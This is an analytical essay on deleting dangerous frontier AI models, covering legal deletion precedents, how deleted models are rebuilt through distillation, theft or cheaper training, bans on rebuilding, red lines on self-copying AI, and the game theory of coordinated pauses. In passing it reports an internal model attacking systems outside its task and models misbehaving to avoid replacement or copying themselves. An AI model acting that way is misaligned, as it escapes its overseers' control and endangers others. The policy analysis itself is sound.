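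Everalbum, a photo storage company, was still in business when the FTC issued an order against it in 2021. It had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition without proper consent. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel quote a statement that the company had to delete the facial recognition technologies "enhanced by any improperly obtained photos". Everalbum had 90 days to delete them and confirm the deletion to the FTC in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

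In 2022 the FTC reached a settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-loss app for children. The companies had collected information from children under 13 without their parents' permission. The settlement required them to delete the information, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million.

The FTC took similar action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023. Rite Aid had used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and the FTC said the system had wrongly flagged customers, especially women and people of colour. The company had to delete the images and any models developed from them, and tell outside firms that had received them to do the same.

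These orders relied mostly on the company's word. A false sworn statement is a crime, which gives managers a strong reason to search properly, but it doesn't help them find a copy they have forgotten. The FTC's task was also easier than deleting a frontier model would be, because the models were small and specialised and few outsiders had any use for a stolen one. If Everalbum had overlooked a backup of its facial recognition software, it would have breached privacy law, whereas an overlooked backup of a model that can break into well-defended computer systems could do far more harm.

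The remedy may be losing favour. In 2023 CyberScoop's *The FTC’s biggest AI enforcement tool?* described it as a powerful way to regulate AI while legislators were still debating new rules. In March 2026 the FTC commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures". *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) concluded that the agency might stop using them.

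Copyright owners have also sought the destruction of models, on a larger scale. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and asked the court to order the destruction of all GPT models that incorporated its work. American law lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies, so such a claim depends partly on whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data. Two European courts gave different answers in November 2025. The High Court in London held that the weights of an image generator were not an infringing copy, while a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained memorised song lyrics. Anthropic settled a case with authors that year for $1.5 billion and agreed to destroy the pirated books it had downloaded, but it did not have to destroy any model under the settlement.

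### Misused data and dangerous models

Wilf-Townsend, who teaches law at Georgetown University, argues that the FTC's wording could lead to grossly disproportionate penalties. Ordinary disgorgement takes only the gains from the wrongdoing. Under the FTC's wording, which he calls a "no bad bytes" rule, a company must delete the whole model if any of the training data was unlawful, even if that data added nothing to the model's value, caused no harm and was included without the company's knowledge.

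He accepts that the FTC's cases were plausibly reasonable, but he worries about private lawsuits against the makers of huge models. A claim that would otherwise settle for a modest sum could threaten a company's most valuable asset, giving the plaintiff enormous bargaining power. When he wrote, no court had ruled on the remedy and no statute defined it, so judges had no rules for keeping it proportionate.

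Supporters reply that milder penalties don't deter companies, because a company that has to delete only the data keeps the model it took the data to build. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, complained in the Everalbum case that the agency had previously let violators keep technology that got much of its value from ill-gotten data. Hutson and Winters (2022), in *America's Next "Stop Model!"*, also support the remedy and consider uses for it beyond consumer protection. Deleting the whole model also avoids the need to measure how much one batch of data contributed to it, which is very hard to do for a large model. These arguments are most convincing when a company built most of its model on misused data, and they do little to justify destroying a frontier model because of a few thousand unlawful pages among billions.

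Wilf-Townsend would keep deletion as a remedy but have courts consider how culpable the company was, how much deletion would hurt each side and the public, and whether a milder remedy would be enough. His main objection, that the harmful part may be a tiny fraction of the model, is much weaker when a model is deleted because it is dangerous. A model that can design a pathogen is dangerous as a whole. The dispute would instead be about milder alternatives, such as withdrawing the model and storing it securely.

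The FTC's orders are a weak precedent for deleting a model because it is dangerous. In most of them, the FTC objected to how the company obtained its data, and the company could lawfully build a similar model from data it had permission to use. The Rite Aid order is a closer precedent because the FTC objected to what the system did to customers. Lee (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, observes that regulators and litigants now seek deletion of AI that causes harm in use, as well as AI built on unlawful data, but she considers deletion often inappropriate.

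California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, could take the law further. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of developing models that it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards. The state calls this a public nuisance and asks for abatement, which means removing the cause of the nuisance. A judge might one day decide that the cause is a model. According to the Associated Press, the state currently wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI says California has singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found.

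### Reasons to keep a dangerous model

American companies must preserve relevant evidence once they expect a lawsuit, so OpenAI would take a serious legal risk if it destroyed Internal Model 1 while California's case was pending. The AI Kill Switch Act would also require a company to keep the weights after an emergency shutdown.

Investigators can learn things from running a model that they can't learn from records of its behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to have deep access after such incidents, including the ability to run models. They would try to find out whether particular training had encouraged the misbehaviour, whether the developer's remedies dealt with the cause, and whether the model would have done something worse in other circumstances. Researchers can't answer the last question from logs, which record only the circumstances that arose. METR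 thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, so deleting a model in the first days would cut the inquiry short.

However, keeping a model helps investigators only if they can run it. METR and Redwood Research could not run Internal Model 1 when they investigated the July events, and OpenAI told them its own researchers could not either. While that remains true, OpenAI bears the risk of storing the model, and researchers learn almost nothing from it. Locking the weights away was sensible in the first weeks, but this argument for keeping them weakens the longer nobody studies them.

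Safety researchers also need models that misbehave so they can test remedies. After July, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks computer systems outside its task, and found that the instructions and software around its public products could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. That experiment required a model that sometimes misbehaves, but it did not have to be Internal Model 1. If newer models have the same fault, researchers lose little by deleting the old one.

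The case for keeping Mythos 5 is stronger than the case for keeping a research prototype, because Mythos 5 helps defenders find flaws. But they will no longer need it once a safer model can do the same.

Managers may be reluctant to destroy a model that cost a great deal to train, but that money is spent whether or not they keep the weights. The decision should depend on the cost of replacing the model and the use they would still get from it. OpenAI had little further use for Internal Model 1 because it never planned to sell it. A product with millions of customers could be very expensive to replace, and the company would have a large financial interest in finding that the danger was manageable, which is a good reason to have someone outside the company assess it.

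The least certain reason to keep a model is that it may have interests of its own. Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons when it promised in November 2025 to preserve its models' weights. Its other reasons were the value of old models to researchers and to users attached to them, and the risk that a model will misbehave to avoid replacement. The promise covers released models and, from then on, models in significant internal use. It might not cover a prototype that only a few people used. Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences about its successors, but it did not promise to act on them.

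If models can have welfare, deleting one could be a serious and irreversible wrong. Storage costs little, so it makes sense to preserve harmless models while the question is open. But keeping a dangerous model exposes other people to the risk that it escapes, and it is unclear how much preservation benefits a model that nobody will ever run again. A small chance of wronging a model should not outweigh a substantial chance of a disaster that kills many people, though it could reasonably justify keeping the model if the storage is very secure.

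A company could also encrypt a dangerous model's weights so that it could not open them alone. It would divide the key into, say, five shares, any three of which could rebuild the key. The company, a government agency, a court and two independent institutes could each hold one. Any investigation of the model would need the consent of three holders. Destroying any three shares would make the encrypted file permanently unreadable, because only two would remain. This would not help with copies that had already leaked, and three holders could conspire to rebuild the key. But investigators could study the model before it was destroyed, and the holders could agree in advance on a date for destroying their shares, so that the model would not be kept simply because no one had made a decision.

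## Keeping a deleted model from being rebuilt

Deleting a model destroys a file but not the knowledge used to make it. The company still has its data, code, staff and records of failed experiments, and its rivals have learned that what the model could do is possible. A government that has a frontier model deleted because it is dangerous must also stop people from building another, and they could regain such a model in at least five ways.

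### Five ways back

A deleted model is easiest for its original developer to rebuild, because the developer can skip the experiments that led to it and repeat only the final run. How long this takes depends partly on whether the developer also deleted the base model. Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. According to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, the two share a base model, and GLM-5.3 gained its hacking skills from longer and more varied post-training. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on one set of difficult hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 succeeded at none and GLM-5.3 at 4 per cent. Z.ai therefore needed about two months to add a dangerous ability to a base model it already had.

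Deleting the base model as well may not raise the cost of rebuilding by much. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that by late 2026 post-training would use 55 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute, and pretraining only 7 per cent. If the cost of training a single model is split in the same proportion, the base model accounts for about a ninth of it.

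A rival may reach the same level without copying anything. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, reports put OpenAI about six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point*. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and within days the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found it nearly as good at hacking, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported. OpenAI must have done most of the training before Anthropic's announcement, so destroying Mythos in April would not have delayed GPT-5.5 or made it more expensive. But OpenAI was unusually close. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, which is a better guide to how long an average competitor would have needed.

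Developers can also distil a deleted model into a new one, using answers they saved while the original was running. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97 per cent of the original's abilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. Frontier models are far larger and do far more, and nobody has published a comparable figure for them. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this used to be true but is not always true now, and gives the hacking skills of GLM-5.1 as a counterexample.

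On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build competing products. According to Reuters, one American official said that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on it.

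Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, may show the limits of distillation. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model achieved the most severe kind of attack on none of 41 known software flaws, while the best American models achieved it on an average of 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. This is plausible if a model's ordinary answers contain few examples of its rarest skills, but a shortage of chips could explain the gap equally well. Deletion would make distillation somewhat harder, because developers could no longer query the original about whatever their copy gets wrong.

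Deletion can close only one route, theft of the weights, and it doesn't affect copies already stolen. A thief with a copy needs only enough chips to run the model, not a training run, and could have taken the file in under half an hour over a fast connection. The training code and data would still be worth stealing after the deletion, because they would make rebuilding much cheaper.

Finally, open-weight developers may catch up, and then anyone can download the ability for nothing. Estimates of how far they trail vary with the test:

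- Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January, on a broad index of ability.
- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for hacking in October, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model.
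- *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones.

The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because developers cannot train their models on questions they have never seen. Different tests can give quite different results even for the same model. AISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about five months behind on short hacking tasks, while CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing unit, put it about eight months behind across a range of subjects.

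The gap may now be widening for Chinese developers, who make most of the strongest open-weight models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported in late November that it could grow to nine months as the United States restricts renting chips abroad and American companies get better at blocking distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, expected in June to have an open model rivalling Anthropic's Fable by the end of the year. As of late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on an index of general ability, compared with 65 for Fable 5.2. But Tang meant the first Fable, and a developer that wants to replace a deleted model has to match only that model, not the current frontier.

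### What a $1 billion training run costs to repeat

Training a model to a given level of ability takes less compute every year because developers find better methods and, above all, better data. Researchers measure the rate of decline by choosing a level of ability, finding the least compute used to reach it at different dates, and calculating how quickly that amount fell.

Published estimates of how much the compute needed for pretraining falls each year range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold, according to Epoch AI. The author's own best guess, for all training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three lower estimates, in which the compute needed halves every six to eight months, or falls roughly threefold to fourfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60×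 per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds a sixteenfold to sixtyfold fall for models released between 2023 and 2025, and projects a fall of about twentyfold in the following year.

If a training run costs *C* today and the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, repeating it after *t* years costs *C*/*g*^*t*. For a run that cost $1 billion, at constant chip prices, this gives:

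| Annual fall in compute | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Epoch AI's range) | $500 million | $250 million | $125 million |
| 3-fold (older estimates) | $333 million | $111 million | $37 million |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | $100 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| 20-fold (MIRI's expectation) | $50 million | $2.5 million | $125,000 |
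| 50-fold (high end of Epoch AI's range) | $20 million | $400,000 | $8,000 |

The last figure is not credible, because a fiftyfold fall may be possible in one year but is very unlikely three years running. The lower rates are easier to sustain, and even they bring the cost within reach of many more buyers. Only large companies and governments could afford to rebuild the model at $333 million, but hundreds of ordinary firms could at $37 million, if they had the skill. The table leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, which would matter much more to a newcomer than to the original developer.

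A reader of the *Catch-Up* post objected that MIRI's high estimate depends mainly on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Almost any later model looks efficient by comparison. This is a fair objection to using the estimate as a measure of general progress, but it also means that a wastefully trained model will be cheap to replace soon after its deletion, while an efficiently trained one will stay expensive for longer.

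Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5 scored 150.0, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about an eleventh of the compute. If both companies paid the same price for computing, matching a $1 billion run within half a year would have cost under $90 million. But Epoch labels its compute figure for GPT-5 "speculative", and a single pair could easily be exceptional.

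The estimates are weakest at the frontier, because leading companies rarely disclose how much compute they use. Epoch's database has no figure for any Claude model after February 2025. Most studies also miss improvements in post-training, which now takes more compute than pretraining. And they measure ability by benchmarks, so they may overstate progress if developers train cheaper models to do well on the tests.

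Some of these efficiency gains may also be available only to developers with a lot of compute. In an experiment Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times the compute. A group with little compute would benefit less from such an improvement than the table shows.

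All these estimates come from years without a halt. Better data has driven much of the fall in costs, and stronger models now write some of that data. The largest improvements in method also took a great deal of compute to develop and test, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) likewise models better methods as partly a result of spending on compute. A government that deleted one model while the rest of the industry carried on should therefore expect costs to keep falling at about the present rate. If it also halted large training runs, costs would probably fall more slowly, though nobody knows by how much.

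### Whether switching off Mythos achieved anything

In June 2026, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline, several writers argued that the government had gained almost nothing by restricting them. Krikorian wrote that export controls work only on something that exists in one place, and cited AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which GPT-5.5 completed in two of ten tries and Mythos Preview in three. Uren thought progress in open-weight models had settled the question (*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, 2026).

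The comparison with GPT-5.5 is weaker than it looks. With ten tries each, a difference of one success could easily be luck, and it could also hide a larger difference in ability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* had already reported newer results in May, with six successes for a later version of Mythos Preview and three for GPT-5.5. OpenAI also kept GPT-5.5's weights private, so the government could have restricted that model in the same way. At most, the figures show that the order covered too few companies.

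Open-weight models are a more serious problem for the government. Uren was right about where they were heading but roughly two months early, because in June they were not yet good enough to support the argument. The best of them, GLM-5.2, got as far as step 11 of AISI's 32-step attack on average, while the leading American models reached step 28 or 29. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In July, Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten tries. The later GLM-5.3 built working attacks on a browser component in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

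*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), puts the gap between Mythos Preview and a comparable open-weight model, GLM-5.3, at five months. After GLM-5.3 was released, deleting Mythos Preview would no longer have prevented much harm, because a thief could have done nearly as much with a free download. By Z.ai's own figures, Mythos 5 was still ahead, scoring 78 per cent on a test of turning flaws into attacks, compared with 54 per cent for GLM-5.3.

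Krikorian conceded that controls can add "friction and time". AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software this way. This is a good reason to restrict a model but little reason to delete it, because if Anthropic had destroyed Mythos in April, defenders would have had about the same five months without the tool that found the flaws.

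The delay gained by deleting a dangerous model is more useful when defenders can prepare without the model. Hospitals can stockpile treatments, and laboratories that make DNA to order can improve their checks on customers, without access to a model that designs pathogens. This strengthens the case for deleting such a model, even if somebody will rebuild it within a year or two.

The other reply is that chips limit how quickly anyone can rebuild. alimcforever's strong form of this claim, that nobody else could have built Mythos, is wrong, because OpenAI had plenty of advanced Nvidia chips and built GPT-5.5. The weaker claim that chip shortages slow developers down holds up better. Qian argues that China's main constraint is its supply of advanced chips and memory, and that its abundant electricity cannot make up for the shortage. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Z.ai has postponed releases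 because it has less access to chips, and lists Nvidia's newest chip at 25 times the peak speed of Huawei's next one for running models. Chip shortages have probably delayed Chinese developers by months, though they have not kept them from reaching a given level of capability. The delay would be longer if a rebuild had to start without any American model to learn from.

### What a ban could forbid

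A law against rebuilding has to define what people may not build. It could name an ability, an amount of compute, a training method or a body of research, and developers could get around each of these in a different way.

The most direct rule would forbid any model that can do what the deleted one could. Regulators can test for this only once a model exists, and the result depends on how much effort they put into the test. AISI limited how much text models could process in its short hacking tasks to compare them over time, and it warns that the results therefore understate what the models can do. On the longer test, one version of Mythos Preview succeeded three times in ten and another six times in ten, so a developer could pass the regulators' test with an early version and improve it afterwards. It could also publish an open-weight model that falls just short of the limit and leave the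 rest of the training to others.

A limit on compute has the advantage of applying before training starts, but it has to come down as methods improve. Suppose a government bans any run that uses more than a tenth of the deleted model's compute. If the compute needed to rebuild the model falls tenfold a year, a developer can lawfully rebuild it after one year. If it falls threefold a year, the limit lasts about two years. The limit must also cover more than pretraining. GLM-5.3 reused an existing base model, so a limit on pretraining would not have covered any of the work that made it dangerous. Lawmakers would also have to count the compute used to train a model's ancestors, including any models that generated its training data, and a developer that used somebody else's model might not know the total.

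Banning a method mostly means banning distillation. A company can forbid it in its terms and cut off suspicious accounts, but a distiller can spread its questions over many accounts that look like ordinary customers. Once the model is deleted, the company has no accounts to watch, and distillers can still train on answers saved on private computers. It is also hard to prove where a model's training data came from, because developers routinely train on text from other AI models, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and people publish such text widely online. A ban on all training with AI-written text would be easier to enforce than a ban on using one model's answers, but it would outlaw much of the industry's normal work.

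Governments could also restrict the publication of research that makes strong models cheaper to train. This would not affect papers that are already public, and the most valuable knowledge may never have been in papers. If better data explains most of the progress, as Epoch AI thinks likely, much of the know-how is in how each company selects and produces its data. Employees take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. Qian cites a study of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom still did in 2025. Even a few experienced people who leave can save a new team many failed experiments. Restricting publication would also make it harder for outside researchers to check the companies' safety work.

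A compute limit and a test of abilities would work better together than alone. The limit would identify the developers whose models regulators need to test, and the test would catch dangerous models that took less compute than lawmakers expected, provided the limit was low enough to include them. Such a rule could plausibly delay large companies for several years in countries that enforce it. It would do much less to stop a small group once the cost of training had fallen to a few million dollars. By then the group might not need to train a model, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within a year.

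### The red line against self-copying

A separate proposal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, is aimed at AI systems that copy themselves, not at people who rebuild them. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and two other organisations launched it at the United Nations in September 2025, asking governments to agree on enforceable limits for AI by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates and the former Irish president Mary Robinson.

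The organisers did not endorse particular limits, but one of their examples is a ban on AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Another would ban systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control of them. They suggest that a treaty set the limits, national regulators license and audit advanced systems, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency check compliance.

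One reader of the call objected that its wording would cover harmless software, such as evolutionary algorithms, in which small programs copy themselves with slight changes until one solves a problem. Another replied that those copies stay inside a single contained program, unlike a model that spreads across the internet. Lawmakers could settle this by forbidding systems that can copy themselves onto machines without the owners' consent.

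The word "capable" is harder to deal with. Whether a model can copy itself depends on both its skill and its surroundings, such as whether it can reach its own weights and an outside network. The same model might break the rule on one company's servers but not on another's. A rule about security would avoid this difficulty, for instance by requiring developers to keep a model's weights where the model cannot read them.

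The part about self-improvement is even broader. One reader noted that AI companies already use AI to write code, run tests and train new models. The reader added that a person could satisfy a demand for human authorisation by approving every step without understanding it, which would not slow the work down. A limit on the share of research done by AI would be closer to what the organisers want, but someone would first have to find a way to measure that share.

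## Getting rival companies to stop together

A company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, which can rebuild most of what it deletes. A long halt would require the leading companies to stop together. Several of their chief executives said in 2026 that they wanted the industry to slow down, but the companies have not announced a joint halt.

### The race as a game

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the companies' problem using a term from game theory for a situation in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. Whether the AI race fits this description depends on how dangerous the companies believe the race is.

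Two developers each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or halt. Winning is worth 10 to a company, and losing is worth 0. If both halt, they share the gains from slower and safer progress, worth 6 to each. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If either races, there is a chance *p* of a catastrophe, which is worth −20 to each. A company that races against a halted rival therefore gets 10 with probability 1 − *p* and −20 with probability *p*, or 10 − 30*p* on average.

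| The company | Its rival | Average result | At *p* = 5% | At *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts | Halts | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Races | Halts | 10 − 30*p* | 8.5 | 4 |
| Halts | Races | −20*p* | −1 | −4 |
| Races | Races | 5 − 25*p* | 3.75 | 0 |

At 5 per cent, each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing brings 8.5 instead of 6 if the rival halts, and 3.75 instead of −1 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies race and get 3.75 each, though they would get 6 each if both halted.

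At 20 per cent, a company whose rival halts does better to halt as well, because 6 is more than 4. A joint halt would therefore hold without anybody enforcing it. But a joint race would hold too, since a company that stopped alone would get −4 instead of 0. Halting becomes the better response to a rival's halt once *p* rises above 2/15, or about 13 per cent, the point where 10 − 30*p* equals 6.

Above that point, the outcome depends on trust. If a company thinks its rival will halt with probability *r*, halting is the better choice when *r* is greater than (5 − 5*p*)/(1 + 25*p*). At a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, the company has to be at least two-thirds sure that its rival will halt. At 50 per cent, it needs to be only about 19 per cent sure. Companies that think catastrophe is likely can therefore stop together with little trust, while those just above the threshold need to be almost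 certain of each other.

### Published models and doubtful assumptions

In the best-known published model, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), teams cannot choose to halt. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, and more safety slows it down. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of "enmity".

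Suppose both teams know that one leads by a margin Δ in skill. If the leader's safety level is *s* and the enmity between the teams is *e*, the second team can let the leader win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it, or cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ and overtake. It will overtake if *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader can't go higher than that without losing its lead. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With half the enmity, the chance falls to 60 per cent.

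In this model, danger can increase with more teams, more enmity between them and, surprisingly, better information about each other's abilities. A team that knows exactly how close its rivals are also knows how much safety it must give up to beat them. Proposals for companies to publish their progress could therefore make a close race worse if they reveal capabilities without an agreed limit, though openness about safety measures may build trust.

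Later models lead to less uniform advice. Han and colleagues (2020) found in *To Regulate or Not* that when the prize is near, developers who ignore safety win and society is worse off, but that rules enforcing caution can do harm under some other conditions. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth a race between governments, the race is also likely to end in war, loss of control or a dangerous concentration of power. They therefore consider the race a trust dilemma, like the one in the 20 per cent column above. Companies have less reason to think about war, but their owners and staff would lose as much as anyone if people lost control of AI.

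The switching point depends heavily on the invented numbers. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100 instead of 20, the switch comes at a probability of 4/110, or under 4 per cent. So even if two people agree on the odds of a catastrophe, one who thinks it would mean extinction may see a trust dilemma, while one who thinks it would be an expensive accident sees a prisoner's dilemma.

The companies also have to be about equally worried. If one puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent and the other at 5 per cent, the second will race whatever the first does, so the first does best to race too. Zuckerberg's view that no slowdown is necessary could therefore stop a deal even if every other chief executive wanted one. A deal is also harder to reach with more companies. Five American companies compete at the frontier, so each has four rivals. If each rival independently had a 90 per cent chance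 of halting, all four would halt only 66 per cent of the time, just below the two-thirds that the example requires.

Two other assumptions make the example too pessimistic. It treats one racing company as no safer than two, but a company without a close rival might take more care. If the chance of catastrophe were 40 per cent with both racing and 20 per cent with one, a company facing a racing rival would get −4 by stopping and −5 by continuing, so it would do better to stop even if its rival did not. The example also lets each company choose only once, whereas real companies can resume work if they catch a rival cheating. On METR's trend, a company caught cheating after 11 days would have increased the length of task its models can do by only about 7 per cent.

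Penalties can also change companies' incentives. At a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, an expected penalty above 2.5 would keep a company from racing while its rival halts, and one above 4.75 would make halting the better choice whatever the rival did. Somebody would have to detect the racing and impose the penalty, and competitors are badly placed to do that to one another.

### Coordinated pausing

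Researchers had worked out a plan for a joint halt by 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as designing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses work on similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
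4. The developer contains the failed model, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. The companies resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The pause would also cover the release of similar models, access to those already on sale, and the publication of related research, so it combines a halt with a partial withdrawal. Members could not publish the weights of frontier models, because they could not then restrict access to them. This rule would exclude most of the leading Chinese developers.

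This pause starts only when a test finds a danger, unlike the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had requested that spring. That made it easier to support. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous abilities. But Alaga and Schuett do not say what counts as failing or which models count as similar. When OpenAI warned in August 2026 that Astra might be critically dangerous, Anthropic and Google could not have determined whether their own models were similar without details about Astra that OpenAI keeps secret. A shared test of ability would avoid this problem.

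The scheme gives a company more reason to report a danger, because its rivals would have to stop too. But it also gives the company a reason not to look hard for dangers, since finding one would delay its own work. To counter this, the scheme includes protection for whistleblowers and an outside auditor with the right to inspect documents and interview staff.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains how the four versions of the scheme differ in their risks under American competition law.

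| Version | What makes companies pause | Main weakness | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Any company can carry on | Low, since there is no agreement |
| Collective agreement | Promises to one another | Competitors must enforce it | High |
| Shared auditor | Each company's contract with the same auditor | Companies can refuse to sign | Lower, but still substantial |
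| Legal duty | A statute | It needs legislators to act | Very low |

The pauses of 2026 were voluntary and not part of any scheme. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training that summer because of their own accidents, and neither had promised to stop if the other had an accident.

### Offers that wait for one another

Some companies have indicated that they might pause if others do. Hassabis said at Davos in January that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined. Anthropic wrote in a 4 June essay on recursive self-improvement, quoted by Felstead, that it would expect to slow or pause its own work if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

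A binding conditional offer can solve even a prisoner's dilemma. At a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, a company whose rival is certain to copy its choice gets a payoff of 6 by halting and 3.75 by racing, so it halts. For this to work, the rival must be able to see what the company is doing. Neither Hassabis's remark nor Anthropic's essay was binding.

Anthropic's conditions were demanding. Several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms and verify that the others had done so. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. These requirements are sensible for a pause meant to last, but they also mean that the offer commits Anthropic to little, since one company's refusal is enough to release Anthropic from it.

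On 28 July, employees of AI companies asked for the means to make such a deal. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asks the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of AI research done by AI. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi counts 1,224 signatories and reproduces an estimate that they included 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

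These shares are small, but they include prominent people. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. xAI was absent.

The signatories wanted different things from the tools. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban, while another signatory at OpenAI was "not in favor of stopping". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan they did not want a pause.

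Nate Soares thought the statement played down the danger. If experts disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, he wrote, it would be closed at once. thezvi replies that the ambiguity was deliberate and let people sign without agreeing on the risks or on whether to act now. He is probably right that a blunter text would have lost many signatures. But because of that ambiguity, the signatures don't show how many employees would support a halt once the tools existed.

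The statement also addressed a government that had doubts about using such tools at all. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Treasury Secretary Bessent as saying in September, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause."

### Amodei's three steps

Puel (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that in January 2026 Amodei still thought it fundamentally impossible to slow AI down, because autocracies would carry on. On 12 September he published a plan to slow it down. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and models had broken into outside systems.

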